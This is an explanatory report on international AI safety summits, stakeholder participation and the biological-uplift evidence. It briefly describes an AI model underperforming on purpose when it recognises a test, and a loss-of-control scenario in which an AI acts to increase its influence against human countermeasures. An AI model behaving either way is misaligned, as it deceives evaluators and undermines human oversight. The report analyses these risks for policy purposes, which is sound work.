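# How governments, academics, civil society and companies take part in AI safety summits and build a shared understanding of risk

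## Background: the summits, the four groups and what "shared understanding" means

An AI safety summit is an international meeting where a host government brings together other governments, technology companies, academics and civil society organisations to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how to respond to them. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more have followed, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth. Governments usually agree a joint statement at a summit, but it is not legally binding. Each host chooses the name, theme and guest list, so the series has changed considerably.

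### The summits and their names

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023: the AI Safety Summit. The subject was the risks of the most capable AI models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the host's own account of the talks, about 150 people took part. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
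- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). A wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, as the Australian Government noted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
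- Paris, 10–11 February 2025: the AI Action Summit. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page has five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust", and was no longer the central pillar of the event, as Tech Policy Press observed in *From Safety to Action*.
- New Delhi, February 2026: the AI Impact Summit. India turned the emphasis to sharing the benefits of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with plenty of investment and few binding commitments.
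- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027: the Geneva AI Summit. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland picked the plain name to fit ideals of inclusivity and neutrality, as ThePrint reported in *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

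Only the first summit had "safety" in its official name, and the closing texts changed too. At Bletchley the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories in Paris, whose statement is available in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), praised the earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only risks of AI they mentioned as such were those to the integrity of information. The word "risk" does not occur at all in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, which lists "secure and trusted AI" as one of seven pillars. The governments did use the phrase "shared understanding" there, but they meant an understanding of how AI could serve humanity.

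These texts are good evidence of what governments were willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of what people discussed. For instance, the British AI minister expected the New Delhi summit to showcase the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

### What the Bletchley summit was for

The UK government published five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months before the summit:

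1. to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and of the need for action;
2. to settle how countries would go on working together on frontier AI safety;
3. to identify what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer;
4. to find areas for joint research, including tests of what models can do and new standards;
5. to show how safe development allows people everywhere to use AI for good.

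A shared understanding of risk was the first objective, and much of the rest depends on it. Governments can hardly settle what a company should do about a danger, or which tests to develop together, while they disagree about what the danger is. The first objective also includes agreement on the need for action, and a government may accept that a risk exists but think that it calls for no action yet.

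### Frontier AI and three kinds of risk

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, translating and producing computer code. In 2023 the frontier models were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These learn from huge quantities of text by predicting the next word. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model can stop qualifying as the technology improves, and GPT-4, which qualified at the time of the Bletchley summit, no longer does.

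The UK also allowed for some "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform a single task or a small set of tasks, if those systems might have dangerous capabilities.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, deals with risks under three headings.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Participants in the Bletchley session on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made such attacks slightly easier for less skilled people and that the danger would grow, according to the UK government's summaries of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that by then criminal groups and attackers with links to states were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also reports that several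 developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and that people can no longer reliably oversee them. The UK's discussion paper describes two routes to this outcome. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or difficult. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to overcome people's countermeasures. The disposition might come from a malicious person's instructions or from a goal its developers did not intend. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked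 the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Societal risks are harms from the spread of AI through society, such as discrimination, disinformation, job loss and concentrated power. These harms can occur without anyone intending them, as when a hiring system reproduces the prejudices in its training data. The UK focused its summit on misuse and loss of control, and left societal risks mainly to other international forums and national policy.

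The borders between these categories are not sharp. The UK government's discussion paper treats a false story that a model produces by accident as a societal harm, and one that someone spreads on purpose as misuse. The labels also vary between sources. Bengio and colleagues divide the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control among the malfunctions, next to everyday unreliability. By "systemic risks" they mean the effects of widespread use across society and the economy, which is close to "societal risks". The EU's AI Act uses the same term for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

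### The four groups

The UK invited four groups to Bletchley, on the view that they needed to work together to understand the risks.

The first group is governments, including bodies they have formed, such as the European Union. For example, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the roundtable on misuse.

The companies that matter most to the summits are those that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI is one of ten developers listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on a meeting between world leaders and industry leaders on the second day of that year's summit.

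Academics work in universities and research institutes. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in what models can do.

Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions, charities and think tanks. One example is the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects people and society. It was one of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 safety report.

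In practice, organisers draw the lines between these groups differently. Bengio and colleagues thank the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, among their civil society reviewers. By the definition above, the Royal Society could equally count as academic, and NASSCOM belongs with business. Counts of participating civil society organisations therefore depend on who classified them.

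### Multi-stakeholder and multilateral processes

In a multilateral process, such as adopting a United Nations General Assembly resolution, only governments or bodies made up of governments make decisions. In a multi-stakeholder process, governments take part with companies, academics and civil society.

At Bletchley, members of all four groups took part in the talks, but only governments agreed the Declaration. The summit was therefore multi-stakeholder in its discussions and multilateral in its decisions. In Paris, the statement itself also had non-government signatories. Digital Watch's copy lists the AI company Hugging Face, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the university Sciences Po alongside governments. In New Delhi, the endorsements came only from countries and international organisations.

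Hosts use "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" inconsistently. The UK government's summary of Bletchley calls the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a "multistakeholder" body, while the Paris signatories counted its work among "multilateral initiatives". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications expects the Geneva summit to bring all four groups together to strengthen "multilateral dialogue". But at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, a Swiss minister asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Checking who spoke, who drafted and who signed is therefore safer than relying on the label.

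### Three meanings of "shared understanding"

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) announced an agreement "establishing a shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. In the agreement itself, the Bletchley Declaration, the governments put "building" a shared understanding on their agenda for the future. Both can be true, because "shared understanding" can mean agreement on terms, on evidence or on priorities.

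Agreement on terms means that the parties use the same words for the same things. The governments at Bletchley made some progress by adopting a common description of frontier AI, but the related vocabulary stayed loose. The UK government acknowledged before the summit that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. In the roundtable on loss of control, participants concluded that current models posed no "existential" risk. In the roundtable on societal risks, on the same day, others concluded that known frontier AI posed an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights. The two conclusions are compatible, because the first concerns AI escaping human control and the second concerns the survival of institutions and rights. Sources can also classify the same product differently. The UK government excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 from its 2023 discussion paper as narrow AI, whereas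 Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose AI.

Agreement on evidence means that the parties accept the same findings about what AI models can do, what harm the models have already caused and what remains unknown. It does not require certainty, since two governments can both accept that nobody yet knows how large a risk is. The purpose of the International AI Safety Report is to build this kind of agreement.

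Agreement on priorities means that the parties put the same risks first. The participants at Bletchley did not reach such agreement. They considered misuse and loss of control particularly pressing but, according to the UK government's summary, held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

People can share evidence about loss of control and still rank the risk differently. Two researchers could both accept the UK discussion paper's findings that the systems of 2023 could not escape human control, that laboratory tests had turned up many cases of systems pursuing goals nobody intended, and that no one had a reliable way to prevent this in highly advanced systems. One might think that AI development on its present course leads to loss of control by default, and want governments to deal with it before anything else. The other might doubt that anyone can judge how plausible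 such scenarios are, and think the subject distracts from harms that people suffer today. They would disagree about how far laboratory results on today's systems apply to future ones, and about how much weight a severe but uncertain harm deserves, so more results of the same kind might not change either's mind. The UK government found both positions among experts. More than two years later, the 2026 safety report found that some experts still considered loss of control implausible while others thought it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

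Governments can also agree on a priority before the evidence is settled. In the Bletchley Declaration, they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern while experts still disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk.

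## Deciding whether governments need the other groups

Governments could discuss AI risks among themselves, as they do in most diplomacy, but the UK also invited academics, civil society and companies to the Bletchley summit. It explained why in its published introduction to the summit, in a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 26 October 2023, and in the Declaration it agreed with the other governments.

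### The UK's argument

None of these texts sets out the whole argument, but together they supply four premises:

1. The risks are hard to predict. The UK government wrote in its introduction that a system's design, uses and training data can interact in ways that are "near impossible to predict".
2. The relevant knowledge is spread out. Governments, academics, companies and civil society groups therefore "need to work together to understand these risks".
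3. Companies control the systems. Only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, according to Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*.
4. Time is short. The government expected models many times more powerful than those of 2023 to appear soon, possibly within reach of people who wished the country harm.

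The UK concluded from this that the four groups had to talk to each other. Sunak added that countries could not hope to work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them.

The claim became stronger after the summit. In its summary of the event, the UK government attributed to the Declaration the view that "no single part of society" can address the impacts of frontier AI alone. Ministers repeated this a week later in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Declaration, as published by the UK government, contains no such sentence. The signatories wrote that "all actors have a role to play" and will need to work together, which still leaves room for governments to do most of the work.

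### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that the risks are hard to predict. In the biological research described below, for example, written tests and laboratory work gave quite different results. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, also warned in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is a very inexact process. This unpredictability is a reason to have many observers, because the first signs of harm may appear where no developer is looking. On its own, it is a poor reason for a bigger meeting, since more participants may only produce more guesses if nobody can foresee what a model will do.

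Knowledge is spread across the groups, but a government can hire experts, commission studies or hold hearings without giving anyone a seat at a summit. The UK had already put £100 million into a taskforce and recruited AI researchers to it. Unlike these methods, a joint meeting lets people who interpret the same evidence differently question each other in front of those who will decide.

Some companies keep more control over their AI systems than others. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers also holds the training records and the logs of what users ask. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can test it. Outside researchers also test closed models through their public versions, so Sunak's remark that only developers test for safety is no longer true.

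This premise also depends on a policy choice. A state can legally require companies in its jurisdiction to provide information, which makes it less dependent on their goodwill. Sunak declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, objected that Sunak did not trust companies to assess themselves yet seemed content to let them continue. Sunak's answer was a government institute that would test the models itself. Most of the leading developers were American, so a British law would have had limited reach, and the institute needed their cooperation in any case.

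Urgency can be a reason to keep a summit small or to include more groups early. Large meetings are slow, and the UK planned for only about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Before the summit, a workshop held by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, discussed whether to invite China. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that some participants feared more disagreement, less enthusiasm from other guests and less candour on sensitive topics. Others replied that China would more readily accept rules it had helped to write, and that a later invitation might achieve much less. Hosts face a similar trade-off with companies and civil society, who may reject a text they first see when it is finished.

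The four premises make a strong case for getting information from every group and a weaker one for having them all meet together. They give no reason to let every group make the decisions, and the UK did not propose that. Sunak said that only nation states have the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe.

### What each group contributes

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from an international organisation based in Beijing, describes how the groups depend on each other for different things. States rely on companies' technical capabilities and researchers' knowledge, while companies need a favourable policy environment and public trust. The groups also have different interests, and each has typical blind spots.

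| Group | What it knows or can do | What it may gain | What it may lose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Secret intelligence; making and enforcing law; committing a country | Access to models and expertise; prestige and investment for the host | Freedom to act alone; credibility if a warning proves wrong | Technical detail; harm to people abroad; risks from their own programmes |
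| Companies | Unreleased models and usage records; changing or withdrawing a model | Influence on rules; public trust; standards that also bind rivals | Trade secrets; time; freedom from regulation | Harm that involves other companies' products, or that costs the company nothing |
| Academics | Methods for separating cause from coincidence; expertise in fields such as virology | Access to models and data; funding; a hearing from ministers | Independence; time for other research | The newest models, because careful studies take months; what is politically feasible |
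| Civil society | Reports from people whom AI affects; freedom to criticise in public | A say in which risks come first; information | Credibility, if its presence lends support to decisions it could not change | Unreleased systems; risks that have no victims yet; people whom no organisation represents |

The UK, as host, had its own interests in the summit. The government told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", and Sunak hoped that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The argument for a broad meeting may still be right, but a host seeking prestige has a reason to want famous guests and an agreed text, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

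The civil society row is the hardest to support with evidence. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the public, users and civil society organisations report "risk signals and actual impacts" and take part in public oversight. This division of labour is plausible, but the recommendation does not show that organisations already collect such reports well or that governments act on them.

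### An example: does a model help someone make a biological weapon?

Researchers assess whether a model adds to the danger of a biological attack by measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other resources, such as an internet search. Uplift depends on the model, the person's skills, the available equipment and the stage of the work, and no single group can observe all of these.

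A company can test a model before anyone else has it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an unreleased version of Beam, its own model, would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, another developer's model, would. Outside specialists helped draw up 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The comparison suits a company deciding on a release because it concerns the risk that the new model would add. It reveals much less about whether anyone could carry out the plan, because participants had no laboratory and nobody checked their plans by experiment. Reflection also acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant.

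Results from different companies are also hard to compare. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's trials with experts are the most relevant measure of biological risk, but companies have no standard method for running them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability, so a low score can mean either that the model is safe or that the test failed to measure what it can do.

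Companies' usage records show what people try to do with AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models that may have been aimed at turning pathogens into weapons. The Greek news site Enikos, describing a New York Times analysis, reported that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. These records seldom show what the user intended. As Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the information needed for a weapon is also needed for an antidote or a vaccine. Each company also sees only its own users' activity, so its records may capture only part of what a group does with AI. Cambridge researchers reported in July 2026 that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used tools from at least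 five AI developers, in some cases to design explosive devices.

Intelligence agencies can look for the people behind the requests. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful biological attacks are rare partly because those who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. Whether AI changes this depends on who the would-be attackers are, how many there are and what they lack. Companies and academics have few lawful ways to find this out. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) says the UK used intelligence assessments for its 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. Without this kind of information, researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice but cannot judge whether novices are the people to worry about. However, outsiders cannot check a secret assessment, and a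 government is unlikely to volunteer evidence about its own laboratories.

Academic methods can show whether access to a model changes what people can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use large language models (LLMs). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

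This does not prove the models were useless, because so few people finished that the data are compatible with a large benefit or a large disadvantage. People with LLMs tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed with an LLM. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean LLMs made success less likely.

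Results were very different for work at a computer. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of practical virology problems, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with LLMs 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices were evidently not making full use of the models.

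For policy, the reason people failed in the laboratory matters more than the failure itself. Improving the models' written advice may not help much if people lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work, but newer models could remove the obstacle if the advice was wrong. Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and RAND, an American research organisation, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The trial is therefore less reassuring about 2026 models than about the mid-2025 models it used. It is also unclear how far the result applies to trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users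 with university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers.

Civil society has contributed to this subject mainly through scientific research. The virology test above came from researchers at two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, and two universities. They sent their results to the major developers months before publication, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI then published plans for virology safeguards, and OpenAI told TIME that it had built protections against biological risks into its new models.

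Organisations that work with patients, hospital staff or people in poor countries could also explain who would be hardest to protect in an outbreak, which public warnings people would believe, and who would lose out if companies restricted biological information. For example, a researcher at a small laboratory in Kenya may find it harder to pass a company's vetting than one at a famous American university. This evidence cannot show how capable a model is, but without it governments may agree on the size of the danger and still choose safeguards that burden people they did not consult.

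Even with all four contributions, people may disagree about what a result means. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for a company. Relman said it had described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and had given steps nobody asked for. The company added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic maintained that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Both sides had seen this kind of output but disagreed about how much difference it makes.

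### Smaller combinations

At a summit of governments only, ministers could discuss intelligence more freely, and everyone present would have the authority to commit a country. But governments depend on information from outside. They can reduce this dependence by building their own testing teams, as the UK did, or by passing disclosure laws, but both take time, and testing teams still need access to the models.

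Scientists alone could probably agree on the evidence more easily than a mixed group. Sunak proposed a panel for this, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. But the countries and organisations at the summit would have nominated its members, so even a scientific panel would have involved the other groups. Scientists also have no special authority to set priorities, which depend partly on values.

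Talks between governments and companies are the quickest way to get commitments about particular models. Garfinkel and Heim note that companies might accept joint commitments at a summit that they would otherwise avoid because of competition and legal limits on coordination between rivals. The safety testing plan from the second day of Bletchley was such an agreement, although civil society representatives attended the session. In these talks, ministers risk hearing only how companies interpret their own tests. In the dispute over chatbots and pathogens, companies would have told ministers that the information was already public, and the ministers might never have met Relman.

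Governments, companies and independent scientists could therefore do most of the work on evidence about severe misuse without other groups. The case for including civil society is strongest when a summit ranks risks or decides who should bear the burden of reducing them. The UK did some of this ranking before the Bletchley summit opened, when it chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

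### What the label can hide

People have called internet governance "multi-stakeholder" for two decades, and the term covers institutions with very different rules. Anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, and participants decide by "rough consensus" without formal votes. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names, gives different groups different powers. For example, governments can send its board formal advice, and the board must either follow it or explain its refusal in writing. At the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, companies can pay to join and work on technical studies, but only member states can change the treaties.

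These differences are in the rules on who can propose a text, who must answer objections and who votes. On a strict definition, a process is multi-stakeholder only if the groups share authority. The process that produced the Bletchley Declaration would not meet this definition, and neither would treaty-making at the telecommunication agency. Much of the internet also runs on private contracts between network operators, so politicians who defend its "multi-stakeholder model" may in practice be defending decisions made by companies.

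Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, warns that people apply the term "multi-stakeholder" to processes that offer little real inclusion and, at worst, are a front for corporate self-regulation or "government policy whitewashing". Carr (2015), in *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, argues that the multi-stakeholder model mostly reinforces existing power. In Carr's analysis, it favours those who set it up, chiefly the US government and American companies, and civil society, which has little power, makes the arrangement look legitimate.

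Some organisations have stayed away for reasons like these. When the NETmundial Initiative, a new body for internet governance, invited support in 2014, the Internet Society and the Just Net Coalition were among the civil society groups that declined to join or endorse it, according to a London School of Economics blog. But an organisation that stays away cannot object in the meeting. An organisation considering a summit invitation can reasonably ask beforehand whether it will see drafts, whether the host will record its dissent and whether its name will appear under the final text.

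### Objections and replies

Apart from the UK's argument about knowledge, broad participation can be defended on moral grounds. Taggart and Abraham's *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world* describes a norm that everyone who affects a global problem, or is affected by it, should help address it. It is less clear whether processes built on this norm produce fairer results. The review in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) found that more research was needed on who benefits from these processes and how accountable and legitimate they are.

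Critics' main objection is that companies gain influence over their own regulators. In *Multistakeholderism*, Gleckman argues that large corporations already govern much of the world economy in practice, and sees the multistakeholder model as a new way for them to try to govern the world. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report also warns of "regulatory capture", where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Defenders can reply that companies lobby governments anyway, and that critics have a better chance of answering them in a mixed meeting than in a private one. Governments can also take advice from companies without letting them vote, as they did with the Declaration.

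This reply holds only if governments can check what companies tell them, and checking costs money. In 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab may gain expertise and access that it could not otherwise afford. But up to two-thirds of its announced resources would come from companies whose products create the risk it studies, which makes independent control of its findings more important.

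The other main objection is that non-government groups lack a democratic mandate. Voters can remove a government, but nobody elected OpenAI or the Ada Lovelace Institute. CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* distinguishes stakeholders, whom a decision affects, from principals, who authorise it, and attending a meeting does not make a stakeholder a principal.

The usual reply, that people need a mandate to decide but not to give evidence, is a good one for the Bletchley Declaration but weaker for the Paris statement, which had non-government signatories. Another weakness is that people can influence decisions without a vote, for example by persuading a host to treat one risk as urgent and leave another to a different forum. Governments' own mandates are also limited. Some governments at Bletchley were not freely elected, and none could speak for people in the countries that the UK had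 not invited, who may also have to live with the consequences of frontier AI.

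## Choosing the risks to discuss and the people to invite

The UK chose the subject of the Bletchley summit before it published a guest list, and that choice strongly influenced who seemed worth inviting. So critics of the guest list were often criticising the agenda too.

### How the UK narrowed the agenda

On 4 September 2023, the UK government announced that the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make significantly worse. Its example was wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Its representatives were beginning formal talks with other countries and some AI developers at the time.

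In its introduction for participants, the UK government narrowed the risks for discussion to misuse and loss of control. It thought existing international processes and national policy could deal better with misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, though it did not want to minimise these risks. The international processes included work by the OECD, the Council of Europe (a European human rights organisation) and the G7.

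The agenda was much narrower than the government's definition of safety. The same introduction describes AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. A faulty algorithm that refuses someone a loan is a safety failure under this definition, but the summit was not meant to discuss such cases. Officials could therefore say they had never excluded bias from "safety", and critics could reply that it was barely on the agenda.

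The UK government's programme of 16 October listed eight roundtables, four of them on risk. One of these four covered societal risks, and its description listed election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality. The description omitted mass automation, which the government had named in its introduction. The other three risk roundtables covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The remaining four roundtables covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

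The organisers prepared evidence for the societal roundtable. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week later that government researchers had demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

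Military AI was largely left out too. The UK government's summary of the summit mentions it as a further risk that was not the main subject on either day, and refers to a separate conference that the Netherlands and South Korea held in February 2023.

### How the scope decided who was relevant

The government planned to invite a small number of people and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". People who have spent years studying loss of control have usually done so because they think it is important, so this test of expertise favours guests who already accept the host's ranking of risks and are poorly placed to challenge it. A trade union may know a great deal about automated hiring and dismissal, but that knowledge falls outside a narrow agenda. However, a union official might have had little to contribute to a discussion of laboratory safeguards.

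A blog from the Edinburgh Futures Institute at the University of Edinburgh objected to the test on safety grounds, arguing that nobody has ever learned more about a tool's safety by narrowing the range of expertise they draw on.

Clifford applied the same reasoning to companies. In a post reported by Tech Monitor, he wrote that because the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", the companies attending should be those building the most powerful models. Many start-ups and investors had wanted to come. *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, an article on the British technology news site UKTN, reports that Clifford denied the aim was to let large companies "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He wanted those building potentially dangerous systems to face proper scrutiny. An invitation can bring scrutiny, but it also gives a company time with ministers that its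 smaller competitors do not get.

The building also limited how many people could attend. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, called the size restrictions a "downside of Bletchley Park" in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), but said they gave his department "focus and discipline" over the guest list and the agenda. UKTN (2023) complained that the government had still not published a list of attendees with little over a week to go. The published list is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which left outsiders almost no time to point out who was missing.

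### The case for a narrow scope

The best argument for the UK's choice is that it filled a gap. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the G7, G20, OECD and UN all deal with AI, but none of them concentrates on the most capable systems. They also argue that a clear scope helps an international effort make progress, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and owed part of its success to its well-defined subject.

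Clifford argued to MPs that a summit covering every AI harm might have taken too long to organise. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. Greater investment generally made models more capable, but nobody could predict what the new ones would be able to do.

Emran Mian, a senior official in the science and technology department, also argued that existing regulators could deal with harms from particular uses of AI, such as breaches of data protection, whereas the government had lacked the ability to test frontier models. Clifford said that outside frontier AI, the technology mostly increases the scale of familiar problems. For example, people could fake a photograph of a politician before AI, but it took longer.

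This argument works only if the other bodies can handle the risks the summit leaves to them. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked Mian whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes of real people) from disrupting an election. Mian did not know and said the department was still considering the question. Clark also noted that public bodies had published only six reports in over a year under a voluntary scheme for disclosing their use of algorithms. The UK had left these risks partly to domestic processes before establishing that those processes were adequate.

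The narrow scope also had a diplomatic advantage. Governments with very different political systems can agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but they would find it much harder to agree on surveillance or political speech, which a full discussion of societal risks would have to include. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, credited the UK with defining the summit's subject precisely. Its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* described the event as a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

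### The case against it

Criticism began within hours of the government announcing the summit's scope. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, and Allan Nixon, a former adviser to the prime minister, were among those who found it too narrow. Many campaigning groups later made the same objection in an open letter to Sunak.

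The most prominent critic was the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action. But she said that other threats were already causing harm and "also feel existential" to many people. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father who is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that a flood of disinformation was an existential threat to democracy. She concluded that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

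This dispute, usually described as one between present and future harms, was also about which kinds of AI to cover. Clifford rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks because the models he worried about were only a year away, and Mian told MPs that the split between the two camps had been "massively oversold". They had a point, since a frontier model might help with a cyberattack long before it puts large numbers of people out of work. But the insurer's algorithm and the facial recognition system in Harris's examples are not frontier AI, so they would have fallen outside the UK's scope even if everyone had agreed that present harms came first.

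Critics also disagreed with each other about whether attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from others. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought it need not be a "zero-sum game", because testing before release, clearer accountability and public involvement help with many risks. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, was less hopeful. Martin recalled in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments had once concentrated on a "Cyber 9/11" or "Cyber Pearl Harbor". That threat came to almost nothing, but the focus on it drew effort away from ordinary software flaws that allowed theft, intimidation and political interference every day.

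Both can be right, depending on the resource. A team that has learned to test models for dangerous capabilities can use some of the same methods to test for bias. But ministers' time and seats at Bletchley were limited, so an hour spent on loss of control could not be spent on elections. Martin's historical comparison has weakened since 2023, at least for misuse, because criminals and state-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still useful as a warning against judging a risk by how dramatic it sounds.

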